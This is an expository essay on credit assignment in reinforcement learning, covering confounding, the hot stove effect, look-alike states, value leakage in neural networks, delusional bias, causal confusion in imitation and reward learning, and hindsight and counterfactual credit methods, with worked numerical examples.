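The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished between seeing that something is the case and making it the case. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes three levels of question in Pearl's scheme. The first, seeing, is about what an observation tells us about the world. The second, doing, is about what will happen if we act, such as whether braking hard will avoid an accident. The third, imagining, is about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the hard braking prevented the accident.

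A lamp controlled by a hidden timer shows how far apart seeing and doing can be. The timer is on for half of all trials. When it is on, the lamp lights and food comes with probability 0.8. When it is off, the lamp stays dark and food comes with probability 0.2. The lamp has no effect on the food. For an observer who sees the lamp lit, the timer must be on, so

P(food | lamp lit) = 0.8

Now suppose someone switches the lamp on by hand. Pearl writes this as do(lamp lit). It breaks the link from the timer to the lamp but leaves the timer itself alone. The timer is still on only half the time, so

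P(food | do(lamp lit)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

The same calculation works for a dark lamp.

| Lamp | Chance of food when the timer controls the lamp | Chance of food when someone sets the lamp by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Lit | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Dark | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A TD learner with a small learning rate that watches the lamp will end up with values near 0.8 for lit and 0.2 for dark. Both are accurate forecasts. But if the learner then gets a switch and uses these values to choose actions, it will predict a gain of 0.6 from lighting a dark lamp. It would give up nearly 0.6 in reward to press the switch, even though lighting the lamp has no effect on the reward. The timer is a confounder, an unobserved factor that causes both the reward and the event that gets credit for it.

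A confounder can even make the worse of two options look better. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors choose between two treatments, one of which is at least as good as the other for patients of every age. But the doctors give the better treatment only to the oldest fifth of their patients, who do not recover with either treatment. In one version, nobody in the records recovers with the better treatment, while 37.5% recover with the worse one. If the doctors gave every patient the same treatment, 40% would recover with the better one and 30% with the worse one. A learner given only the treatments and outcomes, without the patients' ages, would recommend the wrong treatment.

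### Why TD values do not identify causes

The argument that TD learning does not infer causes begins with where its values settle. In a table, a value stops changing on average when

V(s) = the average of r + γV(s′) over the learner's visits to s

The right-hand side contains only the rewards and next states that followed s, and how often each did. With concepts in place of states, each weight stops changing on average when δxᵢ averages zero, which also depends only on what the learner experienced. Neither formula represents why one event followed another.

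Different causes can also produce the same experience. Suppose a second machine has no timer. A coin toss decides whether its lamp lights, and the lamp controls the feeder, so that food comes with probability 0.8 when the lamp is lit and 0.2 when it is dark. On both machines, the lamp is lit half the time and food follows at the same rates. A learner that only watches will therefore reach the same values for both, 0.8 and 0.2, and nobody could tell from those values which machine it had watched. Yet lighting a dark lamp by hand raises the chance of food from 0.2 to 0.8 on the second machine and has no effect on the first.

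Other methods share this limitation with TD learning. A learner that waited for the final outcome would also value the lit lamp at 0.8, and a statistician with only the same records could not tell the machines apart. Telling them apart requires extra information, such as a look inside the machine or the results of pressing the switch.

Bareinboim and colleagues extend the point to the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, which lists the chance of each next state and the average reward for each state and action. These numbers might come from watching someone else act or from acting oneself, and a reader cannot tell which from the list. In a deliberately artificial inventory problem, hidden errors affect both a manager's decisions and the profit. When the stock is empty and the manager orders nothing, the average profit is 0.1, but it would be 0.82 if an agent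 chose to order nothing in the same state.

A method for detecting hidden information does not solve the problem either. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland et al., 2024) compares the values from two versions of TD learning. TD(0) relies on the Markov assumption, while TD(1) avoids it by averaging the actual outcomes. The paper proves that the two versions agree whenever the observations form a complete state, and almost always disagree in a broad class of problems where the observations are incomplete. A disagreement is therefore a useful warning that the learner is missing something.

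For the timer and the lamp, though, each trial is independent of the last, and both versions give 0.8 and 0.2. The learner sees enough to predict the food as well as anyone could without access to the timer, so there is no disagreement to detect, but it doesn't see enough to predict what the switch will do.

### Learning from one's own actions

Most reinforcement learners press the switch themselves rather than only watching, which gives them evidence that the argument so far has left out. *Reinforcement Learning is not a Causal problem* (2019) contends that standard reinforcement learning cannot be causal because its mathematics uses only associations, but this overlooks where the associations come from. Researchers running a randomised medical trial also compare only averages, and the comparison measures a causal effect because they assigned the drug at random.

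Schulte and Poupart develop this into the strongest objection to the argument. An action comes before its reward, so the reward cannot have caused the action. The only other way for the two to go together without the action having an effect is for something else to influence both. If the learner observes everything that influences its own choices, it can compare actions with those influences held fixed. Schulte and Poupart prove that, in that case,

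P(reward | state, action) = P(reward | state, do(action))

and that the same holds for action values, the estimates of total reward to come after taking an action in a state.

They illustrate this with a hockey player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot scores only if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unwell. The player and the goalkeeper are each healthy half the time, independently. A player who knows they are healthy and close has a 1/2 chance of scoring with a shot, whether they consider the shots they have taken or the effect of deciding to shoot. A coach who cannot see the player's health also finds that half of the shots from close range go in. But if the coach orders a shot, the player is healthy only half the time, and the chance falls to 1/4.

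The player never sees the goalkeeper's health, but this does no harm because the goalkeeper's health does not influence the decision to shoot. For this part of the result, the learner needs to observe only the causes of its own choices, not the full state. Choosing at random is a simple way to meet this condition, because a coin toss has no connection with the goalkeeper or the timer. A learner that sets the lamp by tossing a coin will find that food follows half the time whether it chooses lit or dark, and its action values will correctly show that the switch is useless.

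The objection is sound for the values of actions, but a learner may attach value to other things, such as a lit lamp. Suppose the learner tosses a coin before each trial. On heads it switches the lamp on, and on tails it leaves the lamp to the timer. In an average set of four trials, the learner lights the lamp twice, with a 0.5 chance of food each time, and the timer lights it once, with a 0.8 chance. If the learner has a single concept for a lit lamp, its value will settle near (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.6. This is the wrong value both for predicting food when the timer lights the lamp and for measuring what the switch does. With separate concepts for "I lit the lamp" and "the lamp came on by itself", the learner would get both right.

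An action can also have several parts, such as wearing the socks and preparing, and the learner cannot separate their effects if they always occur together. If separate coin tosses decided whether to wear the socks and whether to prepare, the linear rule would settle on weights near 0 for the socks and 1 for preparation.

Random choice is also not enough when the reward comes later and the state leaves something out. In the earlier example with two lights, food always followed blue and never followed red, but the wait looked the same after both. Suppose the learner tosses a coin to decide which light to switch on, and its choice determines whether food comes. TD(0) will still value both choices at about 0.5, because both lead to the same ambiguous wait. Schulte and Poupart's result avoids this problem because their learner's state, unlike a basic TD learner's, includes beliefs about what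 it cannot see, based on everything it has observed so far.

People may find it harder than programs do to observe the causes of their own choices. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent is transparent to itself, which is reasonable for a program whose value estimates use the same inputs as its policy. But Bareinboim and colleagues cite research suggesting that unconscious brain activity shapes human decisions, and conclude that people have trouble identifying everything that influences their actions. For example, someone in the first hours of a cold might want ginger tea without knowing why, become ill that evening, and blame the tea.

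Confounding can return when a program learns from someone else's records. Schulte and Poupart describe a driving program that learns from drone footage of human drivers. The drivers brake when they see the brake lights of the car in front, but the footage does not show those lights, so the program might misjudge what braking does. Recorded data does not always cause this problem. AlphaGo first learned from the games of human Go experts, and it had the same information about the position as they did because both players in Go can see the whole board.

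Even ideal action values measure only average reward, whereas Minsky's problem was how to divide the credit for a particular win. Li and colleagues describe a task in which an agent's first choice leads down one of two branches. On one branch, its last choice determines whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the other, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal chance, whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent is on the second branch, values each last action at 0.5, and wins. The TD error is 0.5, so the update raises the value of its last action, crediting the action for a win that was due to luck. Losses will lower the value by as much, and over many trials the agent will correctly learn that both actions are worth the same.

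Schulte and Poupart accept that their result does not cover questions about a single occasion whose outcome is already known, such as "I passed and we failed to score; would a shot have gone in?" Answering such a question requires a causal model, even if the learner took all the actions itself. Some newer algorithms assign credit by estimating the answers to these questions.

TD learning therefore does not identify causes when the learner only watches. It can identify the average effects of the learner's own actions if the learner observes whatever influences its choices, tries every action often enough, and has a state that contains everything relevant to later rewards. The update rule is the same in both cases, but it is applied to different experience.

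### Does the update need a model of the cause?

Byrnes's claim that an update like TD learning assumes the learner "has properly modeled the cause of the reward" is too strong if taken literally. The update runs whether or not the learner has modelled anything, and it includes no check for a cause. A learner with only a table of action values can also discover that the lamp switch is useless by pressing it at random, without knowing that a timer exists.

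A learner with a correct model can still assign credit incorrectly. A student may know that socks do not affect exams, but under the linear rule the socks still gain value if their feature is active when the result arrives. In Byrnes's cocaine example, too, knowledge alone did not change his values.

The claim works better as an explanation of mistakes like the one about Tessa and Jessa. In Byrnes's account, value goes to concepts, and the world model determines which concepts are active. If the world model identifies the wrong twin, the update can't correct the mistake. There is some evidence that people's beliefs about what happened direct their credit. Moran's *Retrospective Model-Based Inference Guides Model-Free Credit Assignment* considers cases in which people learn the relevant facts only afterwards, such as an employee who asks for a raise and finds out days later what mood the employer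 was in. As the title indicates, people's later inferences guide where the credit goes, even in simpler learning that does not itself use a world model. So a victim who found out that Tessa threw the punch might be able to redirect some of the blame, though the fear of Jessa need not disappear at once.

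## Conditions under which the wrong thing gets the credit

Many learners do not try every action often enough, or cannot observe everything that matters. Some use a neural network that cannot represent the correct values, or have no concept for the real cause. More data corrects some of the resulting mistakes but strengthens others.

### A coincidence that the learner never tests

Suppose an agent can either turn in a circle or stand still, and food arrives on every trial whatever it does. The food gives a reward of 1 and nothing follows it. Both actions start with a value of 0, and the learning rate α is 0.5. On the first trial the agent happens to turn. The TD error is 1, so the value of turning rises to 0.5, while the value of standing still remains 0.

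A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest value, will now turn on every trial. The value of turning rises to 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. The agent never stands still, so it never learns that this also brings food. Psychologists have reported such rituals in pigeons.

The value of 1 for turning is a correct forecast, because food does follow. The value of 0 for standing still is wrong, and it makes the agent behave as if turning gains it a whole unit of food, when it gains nothing. If the effort of each turn reduced the reward by 0.1, the value of turning would approach 0.9 and the agent would keep turning. If turning took no effort and the food stopped altogether, the value would halve on every trial without reaching 0, so the agent would still turn.

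Exploration corrects the mistake. Suppose the agent picks an action at random on one trial in ten. Half of these picks will be standing still, so the agent tries it on about one trial in 20. The learned value of standing still is 0.5 after the first attempt and 0.94 after the fourth, which comes after roughly 80 trials. At that point, an agent that loses 0.1 of reward for each turn will give up the ritual.

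A quicker remedy is to start both values too high, for example at 2. The first turn lowers the value of turning to 1.5, so standing still looks better and the agent tries it on the next trial. This works only at the beginning, because once both values have settled, the agent has no reason to test an action again if the world changes.

### The hot stove effect

Choice can also preserve the opposite mistake, in which a learner avoids something harmless and, by no longer trying it, never finds out that it is harmless. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. A learner that repeats its successes becomes biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones.

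Suppose an option pays 2 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 0.5, and the alternative always pays 0. A greedy learner with α = 0.5 tries the risky option first. Half of these learners lose on that first try, give the option a value of −0.5, and never return to it. The option's value can never exceed 2, so one loss takes it below 0.5 and a second loss in a row takes it below −0.25. With enough trials, all the remaining learners will have two losses in a row and abandon the better option too.

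The effect occurs because a learner keeps choosing an option it overrates and discovers the mistake, but stops choosing an option it underrates, leaving that mistake uncorrected.

A learner can underestimate an option even if it only partly avoids it after poor payoffs. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, it draws ten more payoffs; otherwise, it draws one more. The learner then averages all the payoffs. This average would be unbiased if the number of draws were fixed, but here its expected value is −0.141, and it is negative for 58.7% of learners.

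This happens because later draws dilute good first impressions more than bad ones. If the first two payoffs average 1, they sum to 2, and ten further draws with a mean of 0 bring the expected average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single further draw brings the expected average only to −2/3. Denrell proves that the same bias affects a learner that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new payoff, as the TD rule does when there is no later value. In one sense it affects even ideal Bayesian learners, because most of their estimates end up too low in the normal case Denrell analyses, although they are right on average.

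In this milder version the bias fades as the draws accumulate, but under complete avoidance it persists because there are no more draws. Denrell and March found that the bias is smaller when learning is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered, because the learner drops options less quickly. The learner therefore also takes longer to drop options that really are bad.

*Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, points out that other people, such as a friend or an employer, can also break the pattern by pushing someone into an activity that person would otherwise avoid. It also describes a study in which Dittmar and Duchin found that managers who had worked for firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later took on less debt and invested less. That fits the hot stove effect, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment, because those managers may have differed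 from the others in ways that affected both their careers and their caution.

### Situations that look the same

A learner that tries every action can still go wrong if it cannot tell two situations apart. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, a robot leaves an office to go to a printer and ends up in one of two halls that look the same to it but require different actions. If it treats them as one state, it learns a single value for each action, averaged over the two halls.

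This average depends on how often the robot is in each hall. Suppose turning left leads to the printer and a reward of 1 in the first hall, but not in the second. If 80% of the robot's visits are to the first hall, turning left gets a value of about 0.8. If the robot later takes a different route and only 20% of its visits are to the first hall, the value drifts to 0.2, even though turning left still has the same effect in each hall.

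Averaging can also hide an effect completely. Imagine two identical-looking rooms, each with buttons A and B. In the first room, pressing A gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the second room. In the second, pressing B gives a reward of 1 and moves it back. Pressing the wrong button gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that presses buttons at random spends half its time in each room, so each button gives 1 as often as −1. Both buttons therefore get a value of 0, although the right button in each room always gives a reward of 1.

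If the agent can react only to what it sees, a fixed choice works badly here. Always pressing A earns at most one reward and then loses 1 on every step, while choosing by coin toss breaks even on average. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, therefore proposed that learners without access to the full state should consider policies that choose partly at random. An agent that remembered its last button and whether it was rewarded would do better still, because it would know which room it was in and could earn 1 on every step.

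Another remedy is to give the learner extra information while it trains. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) analyses systems in which the policy sees only what the agent will see in use, but the critic also sees the true state during training. This is practical in a simulator, where the true state is available. The paper derives an upper limit on the error for both this arrangement and an ordinary critic. The ordinary critic's limit includes extra terms for situations that look alike to the agent, and these terms disappear when the critic sees the true state. The proof covers only value estimates that are weighted sums of features, although the method has also done well with neural networks.

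The critic's extra information helps assign credit during training, but the agent still needs some form of memory to tell the two halls apart afterwards.

### Delay and distraction

Different situations often look alike while an animal is waiting. An animal that saw a light ten seconds ago may be in the same surroundings as one that saw nothing. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, modelled an animal as many small TD learners, each with its own estimate of the current state. When several states look equivalent, the estimates spread out over them. In the model, this spread explains why animals learn more slowly when a gap separates a signal from its outcome.

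Even when the agent can tell every moment apart, delay slows learning in TD(0). Suppose a choice determines whether a reward of 1 arrives ten steps later, after nine unrelated actions, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. If the agent makes the right choice every time, the estimated value of that choice is about 0.001 after ten trials and 0.59 after twenty. With λ = 1, it would be 0.5 after the first trial.

An eligibility trace also gives credit to the unrelated actions between the choice and the reward, and gives them more than it gives the choice. With λ = 0.9, the trace of the choice has faded to about 0.39 by the time the reward arrives, while the trace of the last action is 1, so on the first trial the choice gains 0.19 and the last action gains 0.5. The agent can correct this only by trying other actions in place of the unrelated ones and finding that they do just as well.

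Long traces also make estimates more subject to chance variation. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which an agent picks one of several actions, all of which eventually lead to the same state and then to a random reward, so the choice does not affect the reward. With ten actions and 100 attempts, a learner that waits for the outcome judges each action from about ten rewards. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, each estimate will typically be wrong by about 0.32, and some actions will look better than others by chance. A TD learner values every action by the state that follows, for which it has all 100 rewards. Its typical error is 0.1, and once its estimates have settled, it gives all ten actions the same value.

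Equal values would be a mistake if the pick did matter but the later state hid which pick was made, as the wait hid the colour of the light in the earlier example. So a low λ prevents a learner from crediting an action for later luck, and a high λ lets it credit an action whose effect is temporarily hidden. The best setting depends on which problem is worse in the task.

Evidence from tasks with hidden information supports the second half of this claim. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that basic Q-learning, a form of TD learning without traces, often performs poorly in such tasks, while Sarsa(λ), which learns action values with traces, often performs very well. *Finite-Time Analysis of Natural Actor-Critic for POMDPs* (2022) studies a similar compromise, where the learner adds up the rewards from several steps before it uses a later estimate. Taking more steps reduces the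 error from look-alike situations but requires more data. The paper's upper limit on the total error has one part that shrinks with more updates and another, caused by look-alike situations, that does not depend on the number of updates.

### Value that leaks between similar states

A neural network tends to give similar values to similar inputs. This usually helps because it lets the learner apply its experience to new situations. It causes errors when two states resemble each other but have very different expected future rewards, like two points on opposite sides of a wall.

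Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, tested temporal-difference learning with an agent that wandered at random through simple mazes. In one maze, a solid wall separated two rooms, and only the lower room contained a reward. An agent in the upper room could never reach it, so the true value of every point there was 0. They trained small networks on 100 random walks and compared the learned values with very precise estimates of the true ones.

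Every network rated points just above the wall too highly. When the networks learned from complete outcomes, the error stayed in a narrow strip along the wall. With TD learning, it spread far into the upper room, because the estimates for points near the wall were based partly on values from the other side, the estimates for points further away were based on those near the wall, and so on. In effect, TD learning gave credit to being in the upper room for a reward that could not be reached from there.

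The paper calls this leakage propagation, and calculates how far it spreads in a simple case. States form a line that starts at the wall, every reward is 0, and the agent moves away from the wall with probability p and toward it with probability q = 1 − p, where p is less than q. If the network's value at the wall is wrong by some fixed amount, TD learning settles where the error s steps away is

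error at the wall × ρˢ, with ρ = [1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)] / (2pγ)

With p = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, ρ is about 0.73, and 5% of the error remains ten steps from the wall. With γ = 0.99, ρ is about 0.96, and 64% remains at the same distance. A learner that gives more weight to distant rewards relies more on its later estimates, so it spreads their errors further. A learner that used complete outcomes would have no error beyond the wall in this case, because every reward it received would be 0.

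The researchers then tried describing each position in a way that kept the two sides of a wall apart. A description they designed by hand from a map of the maze eliminated the leakage. They also had a network learn a description by predicting how far apart in time two positions were likely to be, since positions on opposite sides of a wall are close in space but a long walk apart. This reduced the error too, but by less. They did not claim that this approach would work in more complex environments.

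In their 2019 paper, Penedones and colleagues trained several networks on complete outcomes and used the spread of the networks' estimates to calculate a plausible range for each state's value. The learner used the usual TD target if it fell inside the range, and the middle of the range otherwise. Across tasks that included Atari games, this method was usually competitive with the better of TD learning and learning from complete outcomes. When the range misses the true value, however, the method forces the learner toward a wrong one.

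Leakage can also feed on itself. Q-learning gives each action a in each state s a value Q(s, a), and its target uses the best-looking action in the next state:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Many networks have a separate output for each action. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that when an action earns a reward, such a network also raises the value of the same action in the next state, which usually looks similar. That action then has the highest value in the next state, which raises the target for the original action, and the cycle repeats. If the learner kept replaying one such event, Q(s, a) would approach r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the learner could end up assigning a value of 100 to an action that earns a single reward of 1 and nothing afterwards.

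That figure is a worst case, since other experience would normally interrupt the loop. As evidence for their account, Chen and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game *Alien*, which has 18 actions, and counted how often the best-looking next action was the same as the last one. In a batch of 32 events, chance would produce about two matches, and they found consistently more. This supports their account but does not prove it, because repeating an action often makes sense in a game where the player moves along corridors.

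### Credit for a plan the agent cannot carry out

Q-learning can give an action credit for a reward that depends on a later choice the agent will not make. This can happen when the values come from a limited formula or network. The target assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state, and makes this assumption separately for every state, but there may be no single setting of the weights that produces all of those actions together. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier named this problem delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018).

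Their example has four states in a row. In each, the agent can stop or go on. Stopping in state 1 pays 0.3 and usually ends the episode, but with probability 0.1 it moves the agent to state 4. Going on from state 4 pays 2. Nothing else pays anything, and stopping anywhere else ends the episode. The agent has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, from which it calculates every value:

| State | Value of stopping | Value of going on |
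|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₂ | 0.8w₁ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8w₁ |
| 3 | 0 | −w₁ |
| 4 | w₂ | −w₁ |

The agent cannot follow the ideal plan, which is to go on every time and collect 2, because it goes on from state 2 only if w₁ is positive and from state 3 only if w₁ is negative. The best plan it can follow is to stop in state 1 and go on from state 4 if it gets there, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The weights w₁ = −2 and w₂ = 0.5 produce this plan.

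Q-learning doesn't find these weights. When w₁ is negative, continuing from state 3 looks good, so the update for state 2 raises the value of continuing from state 2. That pushes w₁ up, which lowers the value of continuing from state 3 and removes the reason for the update. If the agent explores on half of its steps, the weights settle near w₁ = −0.235 and w₂ = 0.279. The agent then also stops in state 4, because 0.279 is more than 0.235, and its plan is worth only 0.3.

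Lu and colleagues show that the same conflict can make values grow without limit, and stress that more training data and computing power do not remove it. A larger network changes which combinations of choices are impossible, but any network of fixed size has some it cannot produce. Their solution is to keep several alternative values for each action, record the later choices each value depends on, and discard any value whose recorded choices the network cannot produce together. This provably finds the best available plan, but it takes too much computation for large problems.

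Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) developed *ConQUR*, a version that needs less computation. It penalises a network when its values are inconsistent with the action choices used to compute its earlier targets, and it searches through several networks at once. Retraining the last layer of existing networks with ConQUR raised scores on 59 Atari games by an average of 189%, though a few games account for much of that average, including one in which the score rose 35-fold. In a fairer comparison, against the same number of networks retrained without the penalty, ConQUR was at least 10% better in 16 games, 1–10% better in 19, about the same in 16, and worse in 8. Delusional bias therefore seems to affect real systems, but its effect was modest in most of these games.

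*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) shows that closely related failures can occur even when a learner uses complete outcomes rather than TD learning. These failures come from alternating between estimating values with a limited formula and acting greedily on the estimates.

### Records of someone else's choices

A learner that studies another agent's behaviour has the same difficulty as the observer of the lamp and the hidden timer, because it controls none of the events it sees.

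In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine examined programs that learn by copying an expert. In their main example, a dashboard light comes on when the driver of a car brakes. A program that sees the dashboard can predict the driver's braking very well from the light, even though the light is an effect of braking. When the program drives, the light stays off until the program brakes, so it may fail to brake for a pedestrian. Researchers call this mistake causal confusion. A program that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road instead, and drives better despite having less information.

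A driver's own previous action can mislead a program in the same way. Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames shows a driver braking ten times, for ten frames each time. The rule "do what the driver did in the last frame" is wrong only in the 20 frames where braking starts or stops, so it is 98% accurate. A rule that brakes for pedestrians and is right in 95% of frames would score lower. But a car that follows the first rule never brakes, because it starts out not braking and then repeats its own last action. Longer recordings would not expose this problem, because the rule would still be 98% accurate on them.

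De Haan and colleagues found this kind of failure in simulated control tasks and Atari games when they added the previous action to the program's input. To fix it, they trained a policy that could work with different sets of possible causes, then identified the right set by asking the expert what to do in particular situations or by letting the program act and observing its reward. Both methods provide information missing from the original recordings.

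Lambrechts and colleagues note that a learner that sees only part of the state gets poor results from copying an expert who sees all of it. One solution is to restrict the expert during training to behaviour the learner can usefully copy.

Causal confusion can also affect the reward. Some systems learn a reward function from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better, and then train an agent to maximise it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues found that some learned rewards predicted people's judgements almost perfectly on test data but led to poor behaviour. An agent that maximised such a reward moved into situations unlike those in the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward low. Irrelevant features, inconsistent judgements and missing information about the state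 all made this more likely.

This makes misassigned credit hard to distinguish from reward misspecification. The reward function has credited the wrong features, but the agent that learns from it may be right about what earns its reward, in which case the fault is in the reward.

### No concept for the cause

In all the cases so far, the learner could in principle represent the real cause, or at least some sign of it. Byrnes describes learners that have no concept for the cause. Such a learner has to credit the nearest substitute it can represent.

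Suppose someone becomes ill whenever a meal contains a particular ingredient, but has no concept of that ingredient. Out of 100 meals, 50 contain it, and 45 of those come from restaurants. Of the 50 meals without it, 10 come from restaurants. The person has eaten 55 restaurant meals and become ill after 45 of them. If illness counts as −1 and "restaurant food" is the person's only relevant concept, its learned value will settle near −45/55, or −0.82. The person will avoid ten harmless restaurant meals in every 55, and will feel safe eating at home even though five in every 45 meals there cause illness.

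Another thousand meals would make the −0.82 more precise. Some errors would remain because some restaurant meals are harmless and some home-cooked ones are not, but the person could easily mistake these exceptions for chance.

Once the learner knows about the ingredient, it can correct its mistake, though not immediately. If the new concept starts with a weight of 0, the first restaurant meal that contains the ingredient produces an error of only −0.18, because the old concept already predicts most of the illness. With α = 0.25, the ingredient's weight falls to about −0.05. Most of the correction comes from meals where only one of the two concepts applies. Harmless restaurant meals raise the weight of "restaurant food" toward 0, and bad meals at home lower the weight of the ingredient toward −1.

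Byrnes points out that a learner that starts with no knowledge must go through a period like this, because its world model has no useful concepts early in training. A similar problem can arise later, when the learner replaces a concept it already values. In one of his examples, an AI system values doing what a particular person wants, and at first thinks of that person as having one consistent set of wishes. It then learns that people have conflicting wishes that change with the situation. The value was attached to the simpler concept, and it is not obvious which part of the new concept it should now attach to.

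### Which mistakes more data can correct

More data reliably corrects errors caused by chance, as long as the learner keeps trying the option in question. It also helps the learner credit the right cause when the reward comes late, provided that the states in between carry some sign of that cause. A greedy learner gets no more data about an option it has given up, so it needs exploration or outside pressure to try that option again.

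More walks along the wall could reduce leakage if the network fits the values there badly for lack of examples, but not if the network is too small to represent the sudden change in value.

For the other conditions, a larger amount of the same data makes little difference:

| Condition | What can correct it |
|---|---|
| Situations that look the same | Memory, longer traces, or access to the true state during training |
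| Delusional bias | Values that depend on a consistent set of later choices |
| Records of someone else's choices | Acting in the environment, or asking the expert about new situations |
| No concept for the cause | A world model that distinguishes the cause from its substitute |

Concepts that always occur together belong with these cases, because only data in which they occur separately can help the learner assign credit correctly. The learner may also have no sign that anything is wrong. In the examples of the ritual, the two halls, the hidden timer and the restaurant meals, the average TD error is zero once the values have settled, just as it would be if the credit were right.

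## Assigning credit by asking what would have happened otherwise

The learners described so far credit an action because it came before a reward. Other methods estimate how much the action contributed to the reward by comparing what happened with what would probably have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Most of these methods train the policy directly. REINFORCE, the simplest, runs a whole episode (one game, for example). It then makes each action more likely if the rewards after it added up to more than a baseline, and less likely if they added up to less. The baseline is usually the total the agent expected before acting. An action's advantage is its value minus the average value of the actions the policy would take in that state. REINFORCE changes the policy in the right direction on average, but it can need a very large number of episodes because it credits each action with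 all the reward that followed, including reward due to luck or later actions.

### Working backward from the outcome

An ordinary value estimates what will follow an action. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, worked in the other direction. Their method, HCA, starts from an outcome and estimates the probability that the agent had taken a certain action, given that this outcome occurred. It compares this hindsight probability, h, with the policy's ordinary probability of the action, π, and multiplies the later reward by

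h/π − 1

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and takes each half the time. If it took the first action in half of the episodes that reached the outcome, that action's coefficient is 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0, so it gets no credit, however soon the reward followed. If the agent took the first action in 80% of those episodes, the coefficient is 0.8/0.5 − 1 = 0.6. The second action then has a hindsight probability of 0.2 and a coefficient of 0.2/0.5 − 1 = −0.6.

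Bayes' rule explains why this measures contribution:

h/π = P(outcome | action) / P(outcome)

A coefficient of 0.6 means that the outcome is 60% more likely after the action than it is on average. If h is exact, the average of the weighted rewards plus any difference in immediate reward equals the action's advantage. HCA therefore agrees with ordinary action values in the long run, but it can learn from less experience. Rewards that the action did not affect drop out of the calculation, and every episode provides information about all the actions, including those the agent did not take.

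The agent has to learn h. It does this by training a neural network to predict, from an earlier state and a later one, which action the agent took in the earlier state. This is usually easier than predicting future states, because there are far fewer actions than possible states.

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared HCA with standard policy learning on three small tasks, with 100 runs of each. In one, the agent could walk along a chain of states to a goal or take a shortcut at any point. HCA switched to the shortcut faster, because even an episode on the long path raised its estimate of the shortcut. In another, the first choice determined whether the final reward was 1 or −1, but every state in between looked the same. A learner that relied on estimates from those states could not solve the task. Waiting for the full outcome worked, but random rewards along the way made it less reliable.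 The noise affected HCA least. In the last task, two actions had similar, noisy rewards, and HCA again learned faster.

A second version of HCA uses the total reward as the outcome instead of a later state, and its coefficient is 1 − π/h. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that this lets an agent learn without estimating values. Unlike the state-based version, the second version still worked in the two-action task when the agent could not see which state it had reached. But it did no better than standard learning in the task with random rewards along the way, because it had to learn how the noise affected the total.

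This version is also sensitive to small errors in h. With π = 0.5, an h of 0.02 gives a coefficient of −24, and an h of 0.01 gives −49. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) discusses how hard the ratio is to estimate in practice, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes HCA as still largely theoretical and demonstrated only on very simple problems.

HCA does not rely on closeness in time, but confounding can still make it assign credit wrongly. In the earlier example of a lamp and a hidden timer, the lamp was lit on half of all trials and on 80% of the trials with food, so an observer would give it a coefficient of 0.6. A learner that set the lamp by coin toss would avoid this mistake.

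### Separating skill from luck

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) give the example of Alice in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Alice is learning football and joins a game with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and Alice expected an even game, her baseline is 0. REINFORCE then makes all her actions more likely, including her mistakes.

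Alice can avoid this by changing the baseline after the game. She did not know beforehand how good Megan was, but she knows now, and nothing Alice did made Megan good. With a teammate that good, the expected result was close to 1, so the win was hardly better than expected and Alice's actions get almost no credit.

Counterfactual credit assignment (CCA) automates this correction. One network uses the whole episode to produce a summary that helps predict the total reward, and the baseline depends on that summary. The summary must not reveal which action the agent took. If it contained the final score, for example, the baseline would match the result every time and the agent would learn nothing. A second network therefore predicts the action from the summary, and training penalises the summary more when those predictions are better. Mesnard and colleagues prove that if the summary is independent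 of the action, given the information the agent had when it acted, the method is right on average and its estimates of the advantage vary no more than those with an ordinary baseline.

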